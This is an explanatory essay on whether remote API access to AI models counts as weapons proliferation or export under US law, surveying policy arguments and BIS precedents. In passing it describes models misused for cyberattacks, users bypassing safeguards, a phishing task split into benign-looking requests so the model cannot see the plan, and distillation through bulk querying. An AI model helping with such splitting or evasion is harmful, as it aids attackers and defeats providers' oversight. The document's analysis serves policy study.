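# Should querying an AI model through an API count as weapons proliferation?

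## What a query is and what proliferation means

API access means using an AI model that stays on its provider's servers. The user sends a request, called a prompt, and gets an answer back. An API, or application programming interface, is the set of rules by which one program calls on another, but here API access also includes the apps and web pages through which most people reach such models. A model that never moves is awkward for governments, which have mostly tried to limit the spread of weapons by watching the movement of machines, materials, drawings, and people who can explain the drawings. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department applied those rules to two models made by Anthropic, in an order that, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) describes it, treated remote use of a model as a "release" of controlled technology. Whether that makes sense depends on what a user gets from a query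 and on what proliferation means, since arms-control diplomats and AI researchers use the word for different things.

### What happens when someone sends a query

A modern AI model is a neural network, made of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections. Each connection has a strength, called a weight, and training adjusts the weights over billions or trillions of examples so that the model makes fewer mistakes. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. The trained weights are stored as a file of numbers, and anyone who has the file and enough computing power can run the model.

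With a hosted model, only the provider holds the file. The user sends a prompt over the internet to a data centre, where the provider's chips run it through the weights (a step called inference) and send back text, code or an image. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the user never sees the weights, the model's architecture or its source code. Providers usually add other software around the model, such as filters that block some prompts and answers. The user keeps the answer but can't generate another without going back to the provider, which can refuse.

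Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, and unlike someone who queries a model through an API, a person with a copy no longer needs the developer. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a host can do that the publisher of a downloaded model cannot: monitor use, limit its rate, detect odd activity, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse, and shut the model down. Someone with a copy can retrain it, remove its safety features and pass it on without the developer's knowledge, and the developer cannot take it back. Download sites can delete the file, which Bengio and colleagues think stops many casual users, but a motivated user will find a copy that somebody kept.

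There are steps between querying a model and holding a copy of it. For example, some providers let customers fine-tune a hosted model through the API, which means training it further on their own data. The customer gets a model adapted to a particular purpose but still doesn't hold a copy.

Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, explains most clearly why the two arrangements differ. A trained model is both information, which people can copy and share, and a tool, which people can use. A developer can hand over the information, or can keep it and let people use the tool, much as a keycard opens certain rooms of a building without giving anyone the building. Shevlane also mentions laboratories that screen orders for DNA before printing it. That comparison seems better for weapons questions, because the customer receives the DNA even though the laboratory keeps the printer.

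A query can give people capabilities that a download would not, because running the weights of a very large model takes hardware they may not have, whereas a query needs only a laptop and an account. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) notes that APIs give people with little computing power abilities they could not otherwise reach. The provider of a hosted model still sets the terms of access, though users can sometimes get around its safeguards.

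### Proliferation and dual use

Proliferation is the spread of weapons, or of the materials, knowledge and help needed to make them, to states or groups that lacked them. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)* calls the proliferation of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and of the missiles and other systems that deliver them, a threat to international peace. The resolution doesn't define proliferation, but its demands suggest the intended scope. States must refrain from giving "any form of support" to non-state groups that try to acquire such weapons. They must also control "related materials", which include technology that could be used to design, develop, produce or use the weapons. On this view, a state can contribute to proliferation without handing over a weapon or even a part of one, since a drawing or some help may be enough.

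An answer from an AI model might be help of this kind if the person asking belongs to such a group. The duty to give no support falls on states themselves, but the resolution also requires every state to pass and enforce laws that forbid private parties to assist in making or acquiring such weapons, and to keep export controls on related materials. It does not define assistance.

Writers on AI often use "proliferation" more broadly. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) uses "asymmetric proliferation" to mean that an AI capability reaches some groups sooner than others, whether through theft, independent development, foreign releases or API access bought through an intermediary. These groups include defenders as well as attackers. In this sense, a model proliferates when it reaches a thousand volunteers who maintain free software, even if it arms none of them. The question about API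 access concerns the older sense, in which the spread of an AI capability matters only to the extent that it brings someone closer to a weapon.

Anyone who calls access to a model proliferation should also specify the kind of weapon, because evidence that a model helps with one kind may have very little bearing on another. Resolution 1540 covers nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The order of June 2026 had little to do with those. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that, by the government's account, the concern was cyberattack.

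Dual-use items are those with both civilian and weapons uses. The US rules on exporting them are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), run by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The opening part of the rules, BIS's *Part 730*, counts terrorist uses along with military ones. The EU's definition, as summarized on its official law site EUR-Lex, expressly includes software and technology. A general-purpose AI model easily fits either definition. The label is a problem because it fits a model that writes poems and debugs spreadsheets as well as one that could help a weapons engineer. Shevlane adds that a user may be able to modify a system built only for harmless purposes so that it serves harmful ones. Such modification is much easier for someone who has the model's weights.

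### What export controls do

Export controls are governments' main legal tool against the spread of dual-use items. They require a licence for certain transactions. According to the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), "a relatively small percentage" of the exports subject to its rules require a licence application.

An exporter normally starts by checking whether an item is on a control list. In the United States this is the Commerce Control List, which describes items in technical detail, and a chart shows which destination countries require a licence for each. The EU has its own list, with categories such as electronics, computers and materials processing. An unlisted item may still need a licence because of its end use (what the buyer will do with it) or its end user (who the buyer is). These catch-all rules exist mainly to stop proliferation, and they can cover an ordinary pump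 if it is going to a chemical weapons plant. Embargoes require a licence for nearly everything sent to the country concerned.

Export controls cover information as well as physical goods. BIS counts an oral briefing to a foreign national inside the United States as an export if it releases controlled technology, and it also counts sending non-public data abroad electronically. The EU regulation, as reproduced by EU Monitor, counts making software or technology available in electronic form to people outside the EU. But according to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, technology controls are tied to particular listed items and cover only information "required" for an item to reach its controlled performance. Basic scientific research and information in the public domain are generally exempt. A general-purpose model is hard to fit into this scheme because its makers did not design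 it for any listed item.

The larger difficulty is that an applicant for an EU licence has to tell the authorities who the end user is, where the item is going and what it is for. A company that ships machines can find this out, but one that answers prompts from the public often can't. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* notes that users can falsify their location and hide their identity. It also describes the existing rules as built for discrete transfers of fixed information between known parties, and a conversation with a model has none of these features.

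### What a foreign engineer gains from a query

Suppose an engineer works for a machine-tool maker outside the United States. The firm's machines cut parts for power-station turbines. Very accurate machine tools can also cut parts for weapons, so governments control some of them. The engineer has an ordinary paid account with a US AI provider and asks the provider's model why a machine loses accuracy over a long shift. The model suggests a cause and writes code to correct the problem. The engineer tries the code, reports the results, and gets a better version that keeps the machine accurate.

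Something has crossed a border, and there are at least three candidates for what it was.

| What is said to spread | What the engineer has gained | What remains if the provider closes the account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model | Nothing | Nothing |
| The ability to do what the model does | A skilled helper, on call | Whatever the engineer learned or built with its help |
| The particular answer | One working fix | The fix, and any copies of it |

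The first row is the easiest to defend. Rozenshtein notes that a control on weights alone would not affect ordinary users of a hosted model, because the weights never leave the provider's servers. It would apply to the provider's foreign employees, who may work with the weights directly. If proliferation means handing over the model itself, the engineer's afternoon of queries was not proliferation.

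That seems too hasty, because the engineer can do something today that was impossible for them yesterday. Just Security compares a future, more capable model to an on-demand technical consultant who can review a design repeatedly, find faults, and fit each explanation to the person asking. A weapons programme gains something by hiring a consultant, even if the consultant doesn't stay. But the engineer depends on the provider, as a client depends on a consultant. The provider can end access at any time, and until then the engineer gets only what the filters let through. The gain also depends on the engineer, who had a machine to test the code on and knew enough to see that the first version was not good enough; someone with neither would have gained only text.

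On this second reading, it hardly matters what the engineer asked, because the account gives access to any help the model can provide, requested or not. On the third reading, the answer depends on the request. A fix that appears in any maintenance manual is harmless whoever receives it, while a fix that brings a machine up to a controlled level of accuracy might be exactly what the control list is there to stop. The two readings also differ on whether anyone can undo the transfer. The provider can cancel the account but cannot recall the code it has sent. Shevlane points out that, in general, the giver of information cannot revoke it and the receiver can easily pass it on. In this respect the model's answer, which looks like the smallest of the three things, is more like a downloaded model than API access is.

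The three rows are not fully separate, because enough answers can rebuild part of the model's ability elsewhere through distillation, which is the training of one model on another's outputs. This may not take many answers. Bengio and colleagues cite researchers who used as few as 1,000 examples from leading models to fine-tune highly capable models of their own. An afternoon's questions about a machine tool do not amount to distillation, but a firm that sent prompts in bulk and trained on the replies could end up with a model that has some of the original's skill and that no provider controls.

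AI agents also blur the line between having an answer and having the ability to produce it. An agent is a model set up to plan, use tools and complete a task with little supervision. If the engineer had given an agent the whole job, it might have written, run, tested and repaired the control program before sending anything back. The engineer would then have a finished program, which for that one task is about as good as having the ability to write it.

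Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, draws a similar division, asking whether the thing exported is the weights, the act of inference or the capability itself. Hoefer asks this because existing categories fit the release of a file better than a model that replies in real time, and because the government is working out the mismatch through enforcement rather than rulemaking. A rule on weights would not affect the engineer's account, a rule on access would close it, and a rule on answers would matter only if the fix itself were sensitive.

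### Law, fact and policy

People who disagree about the engineer are often answering different questions. One is the legal question of whether the provider exported anything. It appears in nearly those words in the Harvard Law Review, about a person abroad who sends a prompt and receives a reply. The answer depends on how statutes and regulations define their terms, and a lawyer could give it without knowing whether the code worked.

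Whether capability has spread is a question of fact that the definitions can't settle. It depends on how much further the engineer got with the model than they would have with textbooks, colleagues, a search engine or someone else's model. This has to be judged task by task because, as Commey points out, a rival model may be an adequate substitute for finding software flaws but a poor one for carrying out an intrusion. The same API account could therefore add a great deal to one project and almost nothing to another.

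The policy question is whether a government should treat the access as proliferation and license it, refuse it or punish it. Answering it requires the factual answer and a judgement about how bad the harm could be, who else would lose the model, and whether refusal would achieve anything. The legal answer constrains policy only partly, since governments can change the rules. In November 2026, for example, BIS (2026) issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips and servers, to stop people getting round the limits on shipping them by using data centres in third countries. That rule concerns rented computing power, on which people can run their own programs, whereas the engineer used a model that the provider was already running.

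The answers to these questions can differ. If the engineer got information from the model that the control list covers, but could have got the same information from a foreign model a minute later, there may have been an export in law even though almost no capability spread. If the engineer instead got no controlled information but learned a general method that nobody else could have explained, capability did spread, but the law may not cover it. And if the engineer works for a close ally's turbine industry, a government might accept that capability spread and that the law applies, and still gladly grant the licence.

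## The arguments for and against calling access proliferation

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the best-known proposal for AI nonproliferation, does not treat a query as proliferation. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. It proposes that governments keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and small pariah states, as they have tried to do with nuclear material. Governments would control advanced chips as they do enriched uranium, with licences, inspections and a record of where every chip is. Developers would guard their models' weights against theft and would not publish those of the most dangerous models, because published weights are "irreversibly proliferated".

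Hendrycks and colleagues ask for less when models stay on a provider's servers. They want providers to train models to refuse dangerous requests, filter prompts and answers, check who their customers are, and cut off users who try to bypass the safeguards. A verified virologist could then get help that an anonymous user could not. They doubt that government licensing would work, because good practice changes every year and most agencies lack the expertise to keep up. They suggest presuming developers partly liable for serious harm done with their models.

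The claim that nonproliferation requires limits on API access comes mostly from opponents of nonproliferation. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued against the whole approach in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). In May 2026, they warned in the institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that a government serious about enforcing nonproliferation would have to restrict open-weight models and even API access to capable ones. A few weeks later, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models. Someone can agree with nearly everything in *Superintelligence Strategy* and still think that order was a mistake.

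### The case for

The simplest argument for calling access proliferation is that governments control weapons technology to stop certain people from doing certain things. Controlling technical drawings doesn't achieve this if those people can do the same things by sending prompts. Just Security gives the example of a user in a restricted country who gets a US model to write code for a missile guidance system without needing the weights. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, describes what crosses the border as "access to capability rather than possession of technology". The America First Policy Institute credits the June order with keeping foreign adversaries such as China away from the models.

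But in the missile example the user gains a piece of code, and a rule against supplying that code would keep it from the user without closing anyone's account. Closing the account makes sense only if the provider's filters will often miss such requests. The equivalence also fails when a task requires more than answers. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a biological attack requires materials, specialized equipment and tacit know-how, which people learn by practice and find hard to write down. The argument therefore seems most convincing for tasks that consist entirely of text, and more convincing for hacking, which comes close, than for building a bomb.

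A related argument is that models supply know-how. On this view, people who want weapons often lack skill rather than documents. They can't learn from a manual why their last attempt failed, but they can describe the failure to a model and get a suggested correction, so access gives them help that a ban on documents wouldn't cover. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* calls such a model "the perfect assistant" for a group seeking a weapon of mass destruction. Hendrycks and colleagues think a group like Aum Shinrikyo could do far more harm with step-by-step guidance from an AI. The Japanese cult had limited expertise when it released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000.

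Narayanan and Kapoor reply that information about bioweapons is already widely available online, and that bioterrorism is therefore no more an AI risk than an internet risk. This doesn't quite answer the argument that a model adds something the web pages lack. Their point about tacit know-how is better, because if the skill comes only from practice in a laboratory, conversation won't supply it. Finding out how far typed advice can replace practice requires experiments on uplift, the increase in a person's ability from using a model. The Arms Control Association was also writing about models that run on a user's own hardware. It complained that nobody can detect misuse or enforce safeguards once a model no longer depends on the cloud, which is a reason to prefer hosted access.

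A hosted model also operates on a larger scale than a consultant with a few clients. It can help millions of people at once, and nobody can make them forget what they learned. If the provider misjudges what is safe to answer, the mistake may be as hard to reverse as a leak. The Cipher Brief's *Anthropic Mythos We've Opened Pandora's Box* notes that leaks of governments' hacking tools sped up the spread of hacking methods over the following decade.

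A leak, however, gives everyone the same thing, whereas a model answers one user at a time and the provider can change what the next user gets. When Hendrycks and colleagues write about irreversible spread, they mean published weights and a published bioweapons "cookbook", not accounts. Still, the R Street Institute observes that nothing in the June order stopped an American from querying the model and forwarding the results to a foreigner. R Street takes this as proof that the order was unenforceable, but it also supports the worry that nobody can take answers back. Answers in bulk can also help build a rival model through distillation. CNAS (2026) reports that the White House science office believes foreign groups are attempting this on an "industrial scale".

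The last argument on this side is from precedent. US export rules already cover an engineer's spoken explanation to a foreign colleague, so it would be odd to exempt the same explanation because a model gave it. Reddie notes that if a foreign national's use of a model counts as an export, providing access becomes analogous to providing controlled technical knowledge, though it is debatable whether existing law supports this. The Spectator Australia goes further, saying that Washington has in effect classed frontier models with weapons, as usually happens with technologies that can alter the balance of power.

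The precedent covers explaining a particular technology to someone. A foreign colleague who never asks for an explanation receives nothing, so a rule on access would have to treat being able to ask as equivalent to receiving an answer. Governments have also been wrong about intangible exports before. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that the US government put export controls on encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid those restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

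### The case against

Proliferation is bad largely because the supplier loses control of what it supplied. A company that hosts its model keeps that control, so on this argument hosted access isn't proliferation. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) says that firms providing access are often the best placed to detect and stop abuse. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export Control the Future* expects the work to look more like cybersecurity or fraud prevention than nonproliferation. The Commerce Department seems to have moved some way towards this view. According to AEI's *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*, the department lifted the June controls after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to look for security risks in its models and report malicious activity to the government.

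The value of this control depends on what the provider can see, and Narayanan and Kapoor think it can't see enough. An attacker who wants to trick a company's employees into giving up their passwords might ask a model to summarize social media profiles and then to write a friendly, personal email. Neither request is malicious in itself, and the model has no way to distinguish marketing from fraud because the plan exists only in the attacker's own software. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences must be outside the model. Their example also undermines the claim that a host is in control.

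In at least one large real case, cited in RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group used a commercial model in late 2025 to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets. Hendrycks and colleagues are more hopeful about safeguards, reporting that some systems withstood tens of thousands of attempts to bypass them before one succeeded. That would stop most people, but it might not stop an intelligence service that can automate its attempts.

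Another objection is that AI is a general tool. Weapons controls suit things that matter mainly as weapons, and most uses of AI are harmless or help defenders. Horowitz and Kahn say in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) that AI is "not a weapon at all". That is true, but governments created dual-use controls for goods that aren't weapons either, such as pumps. The objection therefore has to be that restricting a general tool does more harm than it prevents. A provider also can't easily release only the helpful abilities. In April 2026 War on the Rocks explained that Anthropic had shared Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, with only a small group of companies because the abilities defenders needed were in the same model as the offensive ones, so wider release risked a "proliferation event".

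The two camps disagree less than they seem to about when a dual-use technology should spread. Hendrycks and colleagues would let it spread widely if it favours defenders, and restrict it if it favours attackers and the harm could be catastrophic. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept most of that. They think automated searches for software flaws have tended to favour defenders, who can test their own systems first. They cite Google's use of language models to find flaws in open-source software, and oppose restricting such abilities "unless this offense-defense balance changes".

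Hendrycks and colleagues accept that frequently updated software such as the Chrome browser holds up fairly well against attacks. They worry more about power and water systems, where a fix can take years because the equipment cannot stop running or the software's maker has gone out of business. By May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor also saw a real risk to under-defended systems in schools, hospitals and power grids. The balance between attack and defense may therefore depend more on the target than on the model.

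A third objection is that calling something proliferation may lead officials to start from a presumption of denial, meaning that they refuse unless the applicant gives them a good reason to approve. That is tolerable for centrifuge parts, which few people want, but with a technology that hundreds of millions of people use, it gives a small number of officials power over who may use it. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that this power would grow with each new model, and they ask supporters of restriction where they would stop, and whether they would require approval for every release or limit the movement of researchers.

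Much of the commentary in 2026 took up this worry. RUSI calls the process securitization, meaning the recasting of an issue as a threat so urgent that a small group can settle it outside ordinary politics. It accepts that there are reasonable arguments for giving different users different levels of access, but asks who sets the levels, on what published criteria, and how those refused can appeal. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* notes that the new federal interest in reviewing models followed a public quarrel with Anthropic over military use, and that such tools can be used to discipline a company as well as to protect the public. CEPA, a Washington think tank, warns that access could become a privilege that the US grants or removes at will, with allies competing for a place on the trusted list. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade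 Intelligence* (2026) predicts that different countries will get different versions of the same model.

This shows that calling access proliferation may have harmful consequences, not that the label is wrong. Some of the harm comes from how officials make decisions, and they could reduce it by publishing their criteria and hearing appeals. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* proposes a standing forum in which AI developers and outside security experts would decide together which abilities need limits. But a commentary in Lawfare gives a reason to doubt that decisions would be made this openly in a crisis. If civilian agencies can't cope, the work may fall to security agencies, which have a bias towards secrecy and central control.

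Narayanan and Kapoor propose resilience instead, meaning a society's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. In 2025 they argued that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper, so denial will eventually fail, and a society that relied on it will have neglected its other defences. They concluded that governments should focus on defences such as email filters and checks on orders for dangerous biological materials, which work no matter which model, if any, the attacker used. They also think denial leaves fewer models on the market, so that one flaw can expose every application built on the same model, much as computer worms once exploited the dominance of Microsoft Windows.

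Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, a direct reply to Hendrycks and colleagues, that denying access becomes less effective over time. The cost of building the best model in the world keeps rising, but the cost of matching any fixed level of ability falls quickly once somebody has reached it. A terrorist who wants to make a known pathogen needs only the fixed level. Toner would use the time before an ability becomes widespread, which she calls an "adaptation buffer", to prepare vaccines, stockpiles and better-defended networks, and she supports limited delays to lengthen it.

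Hendrycks and colleagues describe denial as a way to gain time to make society more resilient, which is close to Toner's position. They do not claim that it lasts. Narayanan and Kapoor narrowed the disagreement further in May 2026, in a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson finds their account of AI's economic effects persuasive but thinks the dangers may justify extraordinary government action. They accepted that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run, and that testing models before release could give defenders time, but estimated that nonproliferation could provide a delay of a few months at most.

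Resilience also has weak points, and its supporters admit several of them. Toner thinks the buffer may be too short if AI advances very quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor say that the US government has done little about resilience so far, partly because it requires many agencies to act together. CEPA's *The Myths of Mythos* argues that networks already have too many flaws to patch, and favours deterring attackers through policing and punishment. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI, but says their policies may still be right because defenders can't safely slow down while attackers improve.

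### Fissile material, guns, consultants and libraries

Both sides argue by comparison. *Analysis of Key AI Analogies* warns that no precedent closely matches AI across the fifty or more features that matter for governing it, and that relying on one comparison creates blind spots. The four comparisons below are still worth testing because each leads to a different rule.

Hendrycks and colleagues compare chips, which are physical and countable and come from few suppliers, to fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. The comparison suits queries much less well. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI*, agree that a hostile group could do serious damage with a strong hacking model whose safeguards failed, but say that a deployed commercial model "is not enriched uranium" that a government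 can contain without consequences. Hundreds of millions of people depend on it, and cutting them off suddenly leads them to look elsewhere.

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) identifies a deeper difference, which is that nuclear technology has a hard line between peaceful and military work. A country can run a power station without enriching uranium to bomb grade or reprocessing plutonium, and the US has agreements with nearly 50 countries that rely on this line. The partner gets nuclear fuel and agrees not to do the sensitive processing itself. API access is more like this arrangement than like bomb material, since the customer gets the benefit and the supplier keeps the dangerous process. But the products differ, because reactor fuel is not a bomb, whereas a model's answer can be exactly what an attacker wanted.

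The main question in selling a gun is who gets it. Most buyers are harmless, but a seller who ignores signs that one is dangerous has done something wrong. The same reasoning applies to identity checks for powerful models. But a gun, unlike a hosted model, has few uses, leaves the shop with its buyer and works without the seller's help. A hosted model is more like a gun bolted to a bench, because its provider can see every query but often can't see what the output is used for. This comparison fits best when an AI agent carries out a cyberattack itself, because closing the account then stops the attack.

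For most weapons questions, querying a model is most like hiring a consultant, because the help fits the client's own problem. Horowitz and Kahn use a similar comparison to argue against control, noting that a supply of physics PhDs also makes it easier for a country to build such weapons, and that "we don't regulate advanced degrees like we do weapons". Yet governments do restrict what a physicist may tell a foreign weapons programme. They regulate the help and who receives it, but don't stop physicists from giving advice in general. The consultant comparison fails because a service with millions of accounts often has little more than an email address for each client, whereas a consultant has time to consider who is paying and why.

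Narayanan and Kapoor's remark about bioweapons information online amounts to comparing a model to a library. The comparison holds for many answers, which repeat what anyone could look up, and a government that treated them as proliferation would be restricting what people can read. Narayanan and Kapoor recount an earlier attempt at such a restriction. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to post any bomb-making instructions on the internet. The version that eventually passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime. But a library can't debug a reader's code or explain which of three conflicting manuals applies to the equipment in the reader's garage, so the comparison weakens as models get better at such tasks.

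### The facts in dispute

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how much liberty to give up for protection against a rare catastrophe. A good deal of it turns on questions that evidence could answer, at least in part:

- How much further does a weapons effort get with access than with books, search engines and hired experts? If the answer is "hardly at all", there is little to call proliferation.
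- Can written answers replace hands-on skill, or do materials, equipment and practice remain the main obstacles?
- How often does a provider recognize a dangerous user before the useful answer has gone out?
- Do attackers or defenders gain more from the same model? The answer may be different for a web browser, a water plant and a new virus.
- How soon could a refused user get the same ability from a supplier that will not refuse? Narayanan and Kapoor speak of months. Toner wrote in 2025 that it often takes only a couple of years for work that once needed a world-class computing cluster to run on a gaming chip.
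- Would governments, hospitals and utilities use the time that refusal buys?
- Can a government cut off dangerous users without cutting off everyone else? In June 2026 Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality and shut both models down for all of them.

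## Deciding whether remote access is an export

Whether a provider exports its model by answering a prompt from abroad depends on definitions that BIS wrote with drawings, programs and conversations in mind. BIS's published opinions from 2009 onwards suggested that the provider does not. In June 2026, however, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter that the company interpreted as covering ordinary queries, although the definitions had not changed.

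### Four steps in the US test

The EAR apply only to items that are "subject to" them, so the first step is to check whether a model is. An item can be a physical commodity, software or technology. BIS excludes anything that another department controls exclusively, such as the arms on the State Department's list, as well as published software and information. An open-weight model is therefore probably not subject to the EAR, even though Hendrycks and colleagues think that publishing weights is a transfer nobody can reverse.

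A hosted model is harder to exempt from export controls, because its maker has kept the weights secret. According to the Harvard Law Review, Anthropic still had a plausible argument under the exemption for widely disseminated software. That argument would be awkward to make, because if letting the public use a model amounts to disseminating it, then letting a foreigner use it starts to look like a release, which the company would want to deny.

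Next, the item must be something a person can release, which in practice means technology or source code. Technology is roughly the information necessary to develop, produce or use an item, such as manuals, plans, instructions and consulting (BIS, 2009). Source code is the form of a program that programmers write and read, unlike object code, which the computer runs and people can hardly read.

Weights don't clearly fit any of these categories. Nobody wrote them, and nobody can read them as a programmer reads source code, so in some respects they are most like object code. Rozenshtein, however, calls them the technology itself. BIS also classified them as technology in the AI Diffusion Rule, which it issued in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule gave the weights of certain closed models their own entry on the Commerce Control List, 4E091, in which the E stands for technology.

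Whether model weights count as object code matters most for a company's own staff. According to the Harvard Law Review, the definition of a deemed export expressly excludes object code, so a US company can let a foreign employee in California handle object code without exporting it. If weights counted as object code, the employee could handle those too without an export taking place. The exclusion wouldn't help a company that emailed its weights abroad, because sending object code out of the country is still an export.

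There must also be a release, which under BIS's *§ 734.15 Release* happens when a foreign person's inspection of an item reveals technology or source code, or when someone exchanges either with a foreign person in speech or writing. Anyone who causes a release by other means, such as handing over a password, needs the same permission as an exporter. In each case, the foreign person has to learn something controlled. BIS explained in a 2016 rule, which Harvard Law Review discusses, that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that "potential access" to technology is not a release because such access reveals nothing.

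The last step is to identify the recipient. Sending technology abroad is an export to the country of destination. Releasing it to a foreign person inside the United States is a deemed export to the country that most recently made that person a citizen or permanent resident. For example, a release to a French citizen who later became a permanent resident of Canada is treated as an export to Canada. US citizens and permanent residents are not foreign persons. The exporter needs to consider whether the export requires a licence only after completing these steps.

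The case of the foreign engineer with the inaccurate machine tool does not meet the test's release requirement. The provider's model may well be technology subject to the EAR, but the engineer never saw its weights or source code. The engineer did see the model's answer, and whether that answer is controlled technology is a separate question.

### What BIS told cloud companies

BIS faced a similar problem when companies began to rent out computing power over the internet. In October 2008, it received a letter asking whether this brought them under the export rules. BIS replied in January 2009 that it did not, because a company that supplies "computational capacity" provides a service and doesn't ship or transmit any commodity, software or technology to the user. BIS also said that the provider isn't the exporter of the customer's results, since the customer gets the main benefit from them,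 and that the provider doesn't have to ask about its customers' nationality.

The exceptions concerned what a provider sends along with the service. A provider that transmits controlled software to customers exports that software. Unpublished instructions or consulting on how to use the system can also be controlled technology. BIS also kept a separate ban on knowingly assisting weapons programmes, which applies to services too.

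In a further opinion in 2011, BIS said that a cloud provider did not need deemed export licences for its foreign IT administrators (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2013). This is of little use to an AI company whose foreign engineers work with its weights, because the weights are the company's own, whereas the data on a cloud provider's servers belongs to its customers. Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011) questions both opinions and calls the idea that only the customer could be the exporter "a bit at odds" with the usual concepts.

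The closest precedent for API access is BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014). It concerned encryption software on the Commerce Control List that users, some of them foreign governments, ran on the seller's server instead of downloading. BIS found no export of software, and so no basis for requiring a licence, because users only send data to the server and get processed data back. A chatbot works in much the same way, with the user sending a prompt and getting an answer back.

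The 2014 opinion is a strong precedent for AI providers, but BIS added that "there may be export of technology in this context" and did not explain when. National Law Review's *Cloud-Based Export Compliance* (2014) warned that cloud companies could still unwittingly bring themselves under the export rules. This omission matters more for AI than it did for the software of 2014, because a model can provide information that customers didn't already have, whereas an accounting program rearranges their own figures.

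The opinions also depend on their facts, and BIS warned in 2009 that different facts could mean different obligations. The cloud companies in that case could not see which programs their customers were running, whereas an AI provider chose and trained the program itself and can usually see the prompts. These differences don't make a query a release, but they make it harder for an AI provider to argue that it only rents out computers.

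### The case for calling access a release

According to the Harvard Law Review, the government will probably rely on distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Anthropic has complained that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories extracted abilities from its models by querying them systematically. If a laboratory can rebuild part of a model this way, the government might argue that querying is a kind of inspection that reveals the technology bit by bit.

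But nearly all users never train a model. They could in theory distil the provider's model, but BIS has already decided that potential access is not release. Harvard Law Review adds a comparison with object code. A patient engineer can work out something like the original source code from it, yet the rules don't treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. The comparison holds only for people inside the country, since sending object code abroad is an export. For a user abroad, the 2014 opinion is the better reply, because the provider has sent no source or object code.

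Distillation transfers skill from one model to another, but even a successful distiller doesn't get the original's weights or source code. Since the definition of release concerns technology and source code, distillation seems a better reason to limit bulk querying than to count every query as a release.

The rule on passwords applies when sharing a password leads to a release of technology, as it would if the password opened a folder of engineering drawings. Another argument for treating remote access as an export relies on this rule, because a provider gives foreign customers a password or key to use the model. But an API key lets its holder query the model without giving access to its weights.

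The government could instead argue that some of the model's answers are controlled technology. This is more legally plausible than claiming that users receive the model itself, because users do receive the answers. But it would justify requiring a licence only for those answers, not for every query.

US sanctions on Russia already cover certain cloud-based services, but Harvard Law Review doubts that export controls can be read the same way, because the sanctions come from a different statute, which covers "transactions" as well as exports. If anything, the comparison counts against the government, because officials who wanted to restrict cloud services to Russia had a law that covered services and named those services in the sanctions.

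### Two bills on remote access

Congress has considered ending the argument by letting the government control remote access in its own right, alongside exports. Two bills, both called the *Remote Access Security Act*, would do this by amending the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR. The House passed its bill on 12 January 2026. Senators from both parties had introduced a narrower one, S. 3519, in December 2025.

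| | House bill | Senate bill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Items | Anything under the Act's jurisdiction | Items on the Commerce Control List |
| Users | Any foreign person | Governments, companies and people of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea |
| Route | Any network connection | Rented computing infrastructure |
| What the Commerce Secretary must determine | Use of the item "could pose" a serious risk | Use of the item "has demonstrated" a serious risk |
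| Expiry | None | Ten years after enactment |

The difference in route matters most for AI models. Cloud companies sell at least three kinds of service: bare computing power on which customers can run anything (infrastructure as a service), a managed system for building and training programs (platform as a service), and use of a finished program that the provider runs (software as a service). API access to a model is closest to the third, so the Senate bill would probably not cover it. The House bill probably would, since a prompt travels through a network connection. Coverage alone would not restrict anyone's account, because the Secretary would still have to find a serious risk and the department would have to write rules.

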